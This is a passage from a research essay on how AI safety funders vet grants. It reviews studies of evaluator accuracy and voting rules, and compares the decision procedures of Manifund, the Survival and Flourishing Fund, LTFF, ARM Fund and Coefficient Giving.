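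The separate scores are more interesting for grantmakers. A high score for the team predicted that a company would raise $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or survive. A high score for the product predicted larger sums and fewer failures. Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm probably gave too much weight to the team. Companies with high scores for both market and product were slightly more likely to raise $10 million than the ones the firm chose. However, Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations of scores, so part of this difference could be luck.

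AI safety grantmakers also rely heavily on their opinion of the applicants. A team that impresses one funder will probably impress the next. When past grantees raise more money, this therefore only shows that funders have similar tastes, though a grantmaker may take it as proof of good judgment.

Money raised is a crude measure of success even for a business. The firm's highest return came from a company that raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. That company would not count as a success if success meant raising $10 million. Manifund used a similar measure when it valued its early grant to Timaeus by the money Timaeus raised afterward.

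The firm's investment may also have caused some of the later success, because other investors may have followed its lead and the firm helps its companies raise more money. Jang and Kaplan think skill at choosing is the more likely explanation, since many of the companies the firm refused also raised venture capital. But this one firm may not be typical. They cite earlier research on another successful firm, whose scores when it invested were unrelated to how the investments turned out.

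### Peer review and later research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score applications for research grants, and mostly funds those with the best scores. The largest study of whether these scores predict research outcomes covered more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants with a score one standard deviation worse collected 15% fewer citations on average. They also led to 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer heavily cited papers. The differences were similar among applicants with similar publication records, so the reviewers were not just favoring well-known scientists.

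*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzes the same data and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Because NIH now seldom funds applications outside the best fifth, the analysis includes only the 102,740 grants with scores in that range. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Grants in the top 2% did noticeably better than the rest, but from there down to the 20th percentile, NIH's usual cutoff for funding, the scores were almost useless. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth and let NIH choose among them at random.

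These results are compatible. Citations vary so much between grants that a 15% difference in the average is very hard to see in any one case. Fang and colleagues' figure is relevant to an NIH official choosing between two excellent applications, but it is a poor estimate of how well reviewers judge applications in general, because it excludes the weaker ones, which are presumably easier to judge.

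Leaving out rejected applications can greatly lower the correlation. Suppose an evaluator has an *r* of 0.6 across all applications and funds only the top tenth. Among the funded projects, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the true values will be only about 0.3, because those projects all had high scores. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found in the best fifth corresponds to roughly 0.19 among all applications.

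The true figure could be higher or lower. Citations measure scientific value imperfectly, and random errors would make reviewers look less accurate than they are. But Fang and colleagues point out that newer grants tend to have better scores and that papers now collect more citations than they used to, which would create some correlation between scores and citations even if reviewers had no foresight.

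Rejected applications would help to settle this, but researchers seldom see them. US agencies have tried to keep information about unsuccessful applications out of public view, partly to protect the applicants (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021, *When zero may not be zero*). NIH funds a few applications with slightly worse scores than it usually accepts, but they are a poor substitute for rejected ones. Lindner and Nakamura, who work at NIH, found in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that these applications are not representative of others with the same scores. NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found. If the fix works, a project with a mediocre score does well because of the review, yet its success makes the reviewers look wrong.

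Most research on grantmaking has the same gap, because a funder that follows up only the projects it funded can count the bad ones it accepted but not the good ones it rejected. Jang and Kaplan could avoid this because there are public records of companies raising money, whoever the investor is. AI safety funders could do something similar by looking up the applicants they rejected a few years ago. Some will have found money elsewhere, and their work would give at least a rough idea of what the funder missed. The funder still wouldn't learn what the applicants who gave up would have achieved.

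### How far reviewers agree

Finding out whether a project succeeded takes years, but researchers can measure right away whether two reviewers agree about it. They usually report *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who reviewed them. A reliability of 1 means that all reviewers give an application the same score, while at 0 the scores give no information about which application is better.

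Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, imitated the NIH process and found that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. They estimated reliability at zero. People often cite this result to argue that peer review is arbitrary, but it rests on 83 ratings of 25 applications, all of which NIH had funded. With so few ratings, the true reliability could have been as high as 0.14. Erosheva and colleagues also showed that an estimate of zero is quite likely when researchers include only top applications, even if reviewers agree fairly well about the whole range. When they used full sets of applications, 72 from one organisation and 2,076 from NIH, they estimated reliability at above 0.6.

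Discussion can make reviewers agree without making them more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same research project, compared several panels that discussed the same applications. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, but a different panel would have reached different conclusions. Even if a fund's staff always end up agreeing, that is weak evidence that their judgments are accurate.

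The best recent evidence comes from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four research funders and published their analysis plan in advance. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers often call good, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

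Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice real problems about which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest cases, so this doesn't mean they are worse judges. Stable differences between harsh and lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from how particular people reacted to particular applications, so a funder can't correct for it by adjusting the scores of its toughest reviewers. The study's main weakness is that it measures only agreement, and reviewers could all agree and still be wrong.

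Reviewers seem to agree most about weak applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the time for the best ones. Part of the gap arises because fundable scores covered a much narrower range. Still, the finding fits the NIH results and suggests that evaluators are more useful for rejecting bad applications than for ranking good ones. A bad application here is one unlikely to produce good science, rather than one that might do harm.

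### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose each reviewer's score is the project's true quality plus an independent error. The correlation between the average score and the true quality is then the square root of the reliability:

*r* = √reliability

The Norwegian funders' averaged scores therefore have an *r* of at most 0.71 to 0.81, and a single review has an *r* of at most 0.42 to 0.54. Reviewers also make some of the same mistakes, such as overrating a fashionable method, which lowers *r* without lowering reliability.

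In *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) use the same model to calculate how many of the best applications a funder will pick, which depends only on the reliability and the share of applications funded. With a reliability of 0.5 and enough money for 30% of applications, a funder will accept at most about 64% of the applications that truly belong in the top 30%, and at least 15% of the rest.

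The next table shows the value of vetting that the formula gives for each figure for *r*. As before, the average project is worth 1 unit, *d* is the spread of project values, and the funder can afford every project that looks worthwhile.

| Source of the estimate | *r* | Units added per project, *d* = 3 | Units added per project, *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH scores, best fifth of applications | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
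| NIH scores, extended to all applications | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Venture capital firm, among companies it scored | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Norwegian reviewers' averages, if they share no errors | 0.71–0.81 | 0.44–0.55 | 2.36–2.76 |

For comparison, moving to a cause where the average project is worth twice as much adds 1 unit. When the spread is 10, vetting adds more than that only if *r* is at least 0.36, and the venture capital firm's *r* of 0.34 is just below this. When the spread is 3, vetting adds very little at any of the measured correlations. So if AI safety grantmakers are about as good as these evaluators, the case for vetting depends on projects differing enormously in value, or on money being scarce.

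These figures are rough. The venture capital estimate covers only companies that had passed a first screening, so the firm's *r* across everything it considered may be higher. But I would be surprised if AI safety grantmakers did much better.

Venture capitalists learn within a few years which of their companies have grown, but funders of AI policy work may never learn whether it helped.

A low *r* also makes the optimizer's curse worse. When *r* is 0.34, a funder should give an evaluator's score a weight *w* of only about 0.12, a third of the weight when *r* is 0.6.

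### Funds that work on AI risks

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, has tried to assess other evaluators. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) examined the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the advisory organisation Longview Philanthropy runs to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Townsend saw Longview's internal procedures, some or all of its reasoning on six past grants or investigations, and partial information on the fund's own grants. Townsend came to a favourable view, finding that Longview consulted well-qualified advisers, nearly always considered the case against a grant, and coordinated with other funders.

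Giving What We Can's evaluation is good evidence that Longview takes care, but weak evidence that its judgments are right. Giving What We Can spent about ten working days on each organisation it evaluated. Townsend checked one technical grant closely and found that the reasoning seemed logical, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not made. Townsend also acknowledged that Giving What We Can had helped to create the fund and belonged to the same legal entity.

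Longview sometimes forecasts what a grantee will achieve, but it told Townsend that it checked the forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Funders are less likely to renew grants that went badly, so the forecasts for those grants are less likely to be checked. Townsend was able to check the forecasts for one older grant, and the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected.

Giving What We Can also evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought its procedures had more room for improvement. It still found no clear reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, and planned to split its money for such funds equally between them. The split was reasonable given this uncertainty, but Giving What We Can had access to private documents and still could not tell which of two well-known funds did more good.

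Coefficient Giving has staff forecast each grant's success and check the result later, which could produce better evidence, depending on how it scores the forecasts. Suppose 70 of 100 grants meet their goals. A grantmaker who gave all 100 a 70% chance would look perfectly calibrated without having shown any ability to tell them apart. A better test is whether grants with high forecasts succeeded more often than grants with low ones. Even that would only test how well grantmakers predict whether grantees will meet their goals, not whether the projects will do good or harm.

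### Outcomes that stop at zero

None of these studies tests whether an evaluator can foresee harm. They measure outcomes by money raised, citations or goals met. The lowest possible score on each is zero, so a project that does harm can't score lower than one that achieves nothing.

This matters a great deal in the example pool. Suppose a researcher records only whether each funded project did good, and compares three evaluators.

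| Evaluator | Good projects accepted | Useless projects accepted | Harmful projects accepted | Researcher's record | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm | 8 | 27 | 0 | 8 successes, 27 failures | +160 |
| Can't tell useless from harmful | 8 | 18 | 9 | 8 successes, 27 failures | +115 |
| Prefers harmful to useless | 8 | 0 | 27 | 8 successes, 27 failures | +25 |

All three evaluators have the same record, even though the best does more than six times as much good as the worst. Following up the refused projects in the same way wouldn't distinguish between them either.

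Harmful projects can also score well on these measures. Training with human feedback would score very well on citations and money raised, but experts still disagree about whether it made the world safer. A campaign could meet every goal in its proposal and still turn a government against AI regulation for years. Evaluators who learned from results like these would get better at finding projects with large effects, whether good or bad.

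A direct test would need someone to judge whether past projects did more good than harm, preferably without knowing what the original evaluators predicted. Townsend notes that experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative. Some may be good at telling the difference, but nobody has shown which ones.

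## Experiments and surveys: how many approvals should a project need?

A fund that doesn't know which evaluators to trust can still decide how many must agree. In theory, one approval should be enough if bad projects are merely useless, but a fund should require more if bad projects do harm. Venture capital firms make the same choice, and researchers have run experiments in which people vote under looser and stricter rules.

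### What venture capital firms do

For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues asked 55 of the largest venture capital firms investing in American startups how their partners vote on investments. The 35 firms that replied had investment committees of about ten members on average.

For "seed" investments, the earliest kind, 60% of the firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought. Another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal. At the next stage, the share using a champion rule fell to 20%, and it was lower still for mature startups, where more firms wanted a majority or everyone to agree. The firms also reported that, in practice, one enthusiastic partner was enough for a seed investment in 90% of the committees, which suggests that partners seldom use their vetoes.

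Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the same partners switch from one rule to another. The pattern therefore can't be explained by bold firms preferring both early investments and champion rules. The firms say they use the looser rule to "catch outliers", according to *Catching outliers*, a later version of the study by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded one of the best-known firms, has complained that "you get the mush in the middle" when every partner scores a deal.

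Early investments do have more extreme results. Malenko and colleagues obtained the returns on 8,603 rounds of investment. At least three quarters of the seed rounds returned nothing, but the top 1% returned about 125 times the money or more. The top 1% of the latest rounds returned about 20 times or more. This fits the firms' explanation, but the survey shows only what large, established firms do. It doesn't compare the profits of firms that use different rules.

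### When one enthusiast should be enough

Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain why the looser rule might be right. In the model, a startup's value is the sum of many features, such as its technology, market and team. Each partner can judge one feature perfectly but knows nothing particular about the rest.

Suppose a startup has five features, and each of five partners sees a different one. Each feature has a 1% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing. Among the startups worth 100 units or more, 98% have only one outstanding feature. Four of the five partners will see nothing special in these startups, so a majority vote will reject nearly all of the best ones. If the features' values followed a bell curve instead, most of the best startups would be fairly good in several respects, and several partners would notice.

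This disagreement differs from the one in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where everyone judges the same thing and makes independent mistakes, so a lone enthusiast is probably wrong. Here, the enthusiast knows something the others don't. A fund choosing a rule should therefore ask why its evaluators disagree. If they could tell one another what they knew, and believed one another, they wouldn't need a vote.

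The champion rule is best in the model if three things are true. The features must have a heavy right tail, meaning a few are far better than the rest. Enough of the total value must come from the best projects to make up for the moderately good ones that a champion rule misses. And the partners must want much the same thing. If each cares mainly about the feature they know best, they will push through too many pet projects, and a stricter rule will do better.

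In a simulated fund with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one investment returning ten times the money was 56% with a champion rule, 20% with a majority vote and 15% with unanimity. Malenko and colleagues note that these figures exaggerate the difference, because in the simulation what one partner sees is unrelated to what the others see.

AI safety funders may not meet the third condition. They disagree about whether faster AI progress is good, and an evaluator who welcomes it could champion a project that colleagues consider dangerous. The evaluator and the colleagues would disagree about what counts as success, rather than making different estimates of the same quantity.

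The model also limits how bad any feature can be. In an appendix, Malenko and colleagues reverse this assumption, so that gains are limited and a few features are disastrous, as they might be for a lender. This reverses the conclusion. Unanimity is certain to reject the most disastrous projects, while any looser rule accepts some of them.

Neither version covers a field where both extremes are possible. Suppose each feature in the example also has a 1% chance of being worth −100. A champion rule still works quite well, because a disastrous project won't have a champion unless it is also outstanding in some other way. When one partner sees an outstanding feature, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the other four features is terrible.

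But the features may not be independent. The same feature may make an AI safety project both outstanding and dangerous. For example, a benchmark that measures AI systems well is therefore also useful for training them. If 60% of the projects with an outstanding feature also had a feature worth −200, the average project with a champion would be worth 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −20. The champion would fund it, and the evaluator who saw the danger could not block it.

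Letting one champion approve a project unless someone else vetoes it, as 30% of the firms did for seed investments, is better suited to this case. The veto would have to be narrow, open only to someone who can describe a particular way the project could do serious harm. If evaluators could veto any project that didn't impress them, the fund would in effect require unanimity again and would lose the projects that only one person understands.

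### An accelerator's records

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal records of a startup accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and training in exchange for a small share of the business. The accelerator received 9,068 applications for ten rounds of admissions between 2017 and 2019. Judges first scored the written applications individually, then interviewed the more promising founders together, discussed them, and each gave a new score. After two rounds of interviews, the accelerator accepted the startups with the highest average scores.

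Judges working alone scored startups 8 to 11% higher when a founder shared their gender, ethnicity or university. After the group interviews, there was no clear sign of this favouritism. Hacamo (2025), in *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"*, points out that the groups interviewed only the startups that had passed the first cut. Those startups were more likely to have revenue, and the favouritism had appeared only for startups without revenue. The group estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as the one in the solo scores.

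Fitzgerald and Ray then asked whether the group scores picked better companies. They compared 94 startups that the accelerator accepted but would have refused on the solo scores with 88 that it refused but would have accepted on the solo scores. The 94 accepted startups were 14 percentage points less likely to go out of business, and later raised more money. An unknown part of the difference may come from the accelerator's help rather than from discussion, because all 94 had received its training and $150,000 or more, and the 88 had received neither.

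They similarly compared consensus and champion rules, treating a startup's highest score from any judge as its champion's opinion. The two rules disagreed about 111 startups.

| | Picked only by average score | Picked only by highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of startups | 48 | 63 |
| Received the accelerator's money and training | yes | no |
| Going out of business | 11 percentage points less likely | more likely |
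| Later valuation, where known | lower | typically about 46% higher |

Fitzgerald and Ray conclude that consensus is better on average at finding good startups, while a champion rule gives much more variable results but may be better at finding exceptional ones. Hacamo considers this trade-off the distinctive feature of venture capital and wants more evidence on it, but warns that the results could come from a very small number of companies. The difference in valuation is based on only 79 startups and has borderline statistical significance.

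The accelerator's help may also have kept some of the consensus picks in business, which would make consensus look safer than it is. The champions' picks reached their higher valuations without that help, which makes the result more impressive. But startups that failed before raising more money have no later valuation, and the champion rule produced more failures, so the valuations may overstate how well its picks did.

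Like the other studies of evaluators, this one doesn't measure harm to other people, so it can't show whether champions back more dangerous projects.

The accelerator never used a champion rule, either. Its judges gave their scores under a system that averaged them. If one very high score had been enough to commit the firm's money, they might have been more reluctant to give one.

### Voting when one yes is enough

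This seems to have happened at Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm that was turning down startups that later succeeded. It changed its rule so that one partner's yes was enough, expecting to make many more investments. The partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the effect the firm wanted.

Piezunka and Schilke, who tell this story in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, ran ten experiments to test whether people generally behave this way. Participants played partners in a venture capital firm. They read short profiles of nine real startups, with the identifying details changed, and voted on each without seeing their teammates' votes. Four of the startups had grown and five had failed, though the participants didn't know this. In the first experiment, a team gained two points for investing in a success and lost one for investing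 in a failure. The researchers randomly assigned the number of yes votes a team needed to invest.

The table shows the average number of startups each person voted for in five of the experiments. The last column shows the largest difference in each row divided by the typical spread between people. A value of 0.8 is large and 0.2 is small.

| Participants | One yes is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed | Size of the effect |
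|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 business students | 2.86 | 3.89 | | 0.82 |
| 351 people at online seminars | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.65 | 0.66 |
| 328 people, who could also abstain | 3.67 | 4.16 | | 0.36 |
| 410 people | 3.49 | | 4.48 | 0.71 |
| 355 people | 4.04 | 4.58 | | 0.39 |

People were consistently more cautious when one yes was enough. The effect was weaker when teammates talked before voting, but Piezunka and Schilke still found some sign of it. People were also readier to vote yes when a single no could block an investment. They voted for 5.26 of the nine startups in that case, compared with 4.66 when blocking took three noes. A fund that adds a veto to its champion rule should expect its evaluators to champion projects more readily, since they can rely on someone else to object.

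The reason seems to be roughly the one in the theory, that a single yes changes the outcome only when everyone else has said no. In one experiment where a single yes was enough for the team to invest, half the participants first wrote about a situation in which their team had invested only because of them. They then supported 3.45 startups on average, compared with 3.84 for participants who had written about an unrelated subject.

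Another result gives more reason to doubt that funders will correct for the unilateralist's curse by themselves. In theory, a funder should become more cautious as the number of others who could act alone increases. Piezunka and Schilke compared teams of three with teams of six and found no clear difference in how people voted. They suggest that the difference in size may have been too small for people to notice, although a team of six has twice as many people who could make the mistake.

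The last experiment, with 99 executives, varied how much people knew. Some profiles had blurred passages that teammates could supposedly read, and others had highlighted passages that teammates supposedly hadn't seen. People adjusted strongly to the voting rule when they thought they knew less than their teammates, but the rule made no detectable difference when they thought they knew more. This is sensible if they really do know more, but a grantmaker who finds a project through personal contacts will usually feel better informed than other funders, whether or not the others have seen something worse.

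### Does the caution cancel the looser rule?

Piezunka and Schilke combined the votes from two of the experiments into 50 teams to see what the teams would have done. Teams that needed only one yes made somewhat more investments than teams that needed two, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The researchers take this to mean that people's caution substantially offsets the looser rule. The result is weak evidence that caution offsets it completely, because with 50 teams even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance.

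The averages from the first experiment give a rough idea of how much caution offset the looser rule. Suppose that five people vote independently and every startup is equally appealing. At the rates in the table, a team will invest in 72% of startups if it needs two yes votes and 85% if it needs one. If people had voted the same way under both rules, the second figure would have been 94%. By this calculation, caution removed about 40% of the effect of loosening the rule. Real votes aren't independent, since some startups appeal to everybody, so the true share could be quite different.

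Even this much caution would help a large group of independent funders only a little. In the first experiment, people cast about a quarter fewer yes votes when one yes vote was enough. In the example pool, ten funders who can each act alone do 54 units of good in total. If each accepted a quarter fewer projects of every kind, the total would rise only to 62, far below the 115 that a single evaluator achieves. They would do better if they cut mainly the projects they were least sure about, but they would need to be much more cautious than the students were.

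### Mock juries

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors who must be unanimous to convict may vote against their own judgment so often that they convict more innocent people than a majority jury would.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six facing a similar problem. Under unanimity, many people did vote for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction, they didn't do this enough to reverse the rule's effect, and the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

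Voting to acquit is like approving a grant, because one vote is enough. The result suggests that when one approval is enough, people hold back somewhat, but a good project is still less likely to go unfunded than it would be under a majority vote. The model's prediction that clever funders will conclude that they should refuse almost everything seems unlikely to describe many real funders. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of proof, and also found that people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts.

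Participants in most jury experiments know exactly how reliable their information is, unlike grantmakers. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) didn't tell participants this, and participants still voted strategically. So people can adjust their votes to the voting rule without precise odds, but they do need to know the rule.

### From committees to independent funders

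None of these experiments directly tests the unilateralist's curse. Piezunka and Schilke's comes closest, but their participants belonged to one team, shared its score, and knew the team's size and how many yes votes it took to invest. A direct test would give people separate budgets and let any one of them launch a project that hurts everyone, without always telling them how many others could do the same.

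Independent funders are often in that position. A Speculator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund at least knows that there are about 40 Speculators. A new donor who receives a proposal by email may not know whether two other people have seen it or fifty. Piezunka and Schilke say that the adjustment may be weaker or absent when people don't know the rule, so the laboratory results probably overstate how cautious such a donor will be. But participants could lose one point for the team, and a donor who seriously believed a grant could contribute to a catastrophe might be far more careful.

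The venture capital evidence is more useful within a single fund, where people do know the rule. But those firms chose a champion rule for investments on which they could lose no more than their stake. Like them, an AI safety fund could vary its rule, but according to a project's possible harm instead of its stage. A plan to publish a way around a model's safeguards would then need several approvals, however little it cost.

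Piezunka and Schilke suggest that a firm wanting bolder decisions might change its voting rule without telling the voters. A funder worried about harm should instead tell evaluators that one yes is enough to approve a project, and how many other people could approve it. Before approving a grant, an evaluator could also write a few sentences imagining that everyone else had reviewed the project and turned it down. In the experiment, this reduced yes votes by about a tenth. The exercise would take a few minutes, but nobody has shown that the yes votes it prevents are the mistaken ones.

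## Funders' own records: how AI safety grants are vetted in practice

AI safety funders already use most of the voting rules from these experiments. At Manifund one person can approve a grant, at Coefficient Giving several people have to agree, and other funds fall in between. They all publish outlines of how they decide. Readers can fairly easily learn from these outlines who has to agree to a grant, but it is much harder to learn when anyone asks whether the project could do harm.

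### Manifund: one person is enough

Manifund's regranting programme comes closest to a champion rule. A donor divides money among regrantors, who pick projects and publicly explain their choices. Manifund's staff then check that each grant is legitimate and legal and fits its mission. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks. Donors can't veto a regrantor's choice, because Manifund thinks the extra coordination would take everyone's time without improving the grants much.

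The application form asks how a project could be actively harmful, but apart from the staff's general check, only the regrantor has to be satisfied with the answer, so a lot depends on who the regrantors are. Manifund's *Who we’d like as regrantors* asks for good taste, a supply of promising projects, and ideally at least five hours a month. It accepts people with controversial opinions, since the programme aims partly to make funding less centralised. The people it would like to recruit include employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, an organiser of protests against the AI race, and a statistician at Mechanize, which wants to automate the economy. These people presumably disagree about which projects are harmful, and under a champion rule each could fund projects that some of the others would consider dangerous.

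Manifund's main safeguard is that regrantors give their reasons for grants in public. Anyone can read them and object, and a regrantor with a bad public record may find it harder to raise another budget. But objections may come after the money has been paid out, and Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

### Survival and Flourishing Fund: one enthusiast is usually enough

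At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an application that a Speculator has approved goes to twelve "recommenders". Under the fund's 2026 rules, they must at least skim each of these applications but don't have to evaluate it fully.

Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for a project at different levels of funding. For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for one research group above everything else, but value that group's second $100,000 less than the first $100,000 for another group. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money to whatever each values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). They discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the algorithm runs again. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

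This system mostly rewards strong enthusiasm from individual recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants. Only $3.6 million of this was allocated by a simulated thirteenth recommender, which used the average of everyone's valuations and gave nothing to about two thirds of the projects listed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.6 million, nearly all of it from a group of three recommenders and none from the simulated one. FAR.AI got $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the simulated recommender. The simulated recommender had limited money, which may have gone to projects with higher average valuations, so a zero from it doesn't mean that most recommenders disliked a project.

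Tallinn has said that uncertainty about whether a project would help or harm comes up repeatedly in the recommenders' debates. A recommender who still objects at the end can publicly disown a grant, and the fund marks it with an asterisk. Two of the 2025 grants have asterisks. At least two recommenders disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which was still due to receive $667,000. The fund doesn't say whether they expected harm or just thought the money was badly spent. In 2026 the advisory panel of outside organisations could also object, though its opinions weren't binding.

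About $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation also raises money elsewhere. FAR.AI, for example, had to raise about $2.9 million from other donors to collect its full pledge of $719,000. Matching therefore works a little like requiring a second approval, though it offers less protection if the other donors treat the pledge as evidence that the project is good.

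The fund's 2026 rules also require grantees to release their work, including software, openly by default. The rules allow exceptions for work that publication would make less effective, such as the design of components that reveal tampering. If a project might produce a dangerous finding, someone has to remember to ask for an exception.

### Long-Term Future Fund and ARM Fund: average scores

At the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund has now replaced, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund funded the application if the average score passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for much of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9.

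Averaging scores is stricter than a champion rule but less strict than requiring consensus. Suppose three managers score a project and the threshold is 2.9. Scores of 5, 5 and −1 average 3.0, so the fund pays even though one manager expects the project to do slight harm. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 average 2.7, so the fund rejects a project that everyone likes. A single objection can also have much less effect in a larger group. With three managers, a score of −5 blocks the project even if both colleagues give it 5. With ten managers, nine scores of 4 and one of −5 average 3.1, so the project is funded.

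The scale also stops at −5. A manager who thinks a project would be somewhat worse than useless might give it −3, but one who fears a catastrophe can go only two points lower. If a few projects do vastly more harm than the rest, the average score will understate the danger, and the worried manager will have to persuade colleagues in discussion instead.

The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes published disguised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, so that donors could see what more money would fund. One list has nine applications, for amounts from $6,000 to $175,000. They include a benchmark for how strongly language models pursue goals, a book on the law of catastrophic AI risk, a community project in Southeast Asia, and a doctoral thesis that would assess possible routes to bioterrorism.

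The descriptions cover the applicants' plans and achievements but not which projects got money, an omission one reader complained about. They also leave out possible harms. A donor might reasonably wonder how the fund weighed the danger of publishing work on bioterrorism, or whether a benchmark for pursuing goals could help companies build systems that pursue them better. The list was meant to show donors roughly how good the marginal project was, and it does that fairly well. But a dull, safe project and a brilliant, risky one can have the same average score, and a donor might want to fund only one of them.

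The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team previously worked at the Long-Term Future Fund, uses the same scale with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. It is more open about harm than the other funders here. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, fund managers try to screen out grants with a high enough probability of large harm. They worry most about speeding up AI progress and "safety-washing".

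However, the fund doesn't describe a separate step for this screening. After the managers approve a grant, other reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, mainly charity law. Harm presumably affects the decision through the managers' ordinary scores. The wording about probability also needs some care, because expected harm depends on the size of a harm as well as its likelihood. A project with a 40% chance of causing 10 units of harm has an expected harm of 4 units, while one with a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units has an expected harm of 20. A manager who looked mainly for likely harms would stop the first project, although the second is more dangerous.

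### Coefficient Giving: an investigator and senior staff

At Coefficient Giving a grant usually needs both an enthusiast and the agreement of senior colleagues. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, there are usually five stages:

1. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or other senior staff.
2. If they are interested, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the plan, the case for it, the likely difficulties, and what the grantee could do with different sums.
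3. The investigator writes a fuller case for senior leaders, who discuss it and often decide within two weeks.
4. A partner organisation, such as Good Ventures, makes legal checks and pays.
5. The investigator asks for updates, commonly every six months, and looks at the project again if it is due for renewal.

The leaders' approval is effectively the final decision, because more than 99.5% of the grants they approve go ahead. This resembles what Sah and Stiglitz called a hierarchy. In the example pool, a second independent approval would reduce the harmful projects funded from 9 to about 3. But the leaders rely mostly on what the investigator tells them. If the investigator has overlooked a danger, it won't be in the write-up, so the second approval probably prevents much less harm than calculated. Julian Hazell, who made AI governance grants there for two and a half years, considers it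 a big part of the job to argue for good projects to senior people too busy to investigate them.

Investigators consider harm, although it isn't on the list of topics for the investigation. Muehlhauser's doubts about whether regulation helps came from this work. Coefficient Giving wants its staff to think about the worst plausible case, and its criteria for AI governance grants also included whether applicants understood the risks and could prioritize them. Some senior staff can recommend grants from a small budget without the usual approval. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it had basic checks to stop these grants from creating risks for itself. Those checks would catch a legal or reputational problem, but not necessarily a project that was dangerous to everyone else.

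The funder's move towards creating new projects makes independent criticism more important. One investigator may identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it, find the founder and then recommend the grant. That investigator will know the project extremely well, but after months of work may find it hard to conclude that the idea was harmful from the start.

| Funder | Who has to agree | Closest rule | Where harm can come up |
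|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | One regrantor, plus a basic staff check | Champion | A question on the form and public comments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | One Speculator, then usually at least one keen recommender | Mostly champion | Recommenders' debates, asterisks, and the 2026 panel |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Managers whose scores average above a threshold | Between the two | Negative scores |
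| ARM Fund | Managers whose scores average above a threshold | Between the two | Negative scores and a stated concern about large harms |
| Coefficient Giving | An investigator and senior staff | Consensus of a few people | The investigator's write-up and the leaders' questions |

### The shortage of grantmakers

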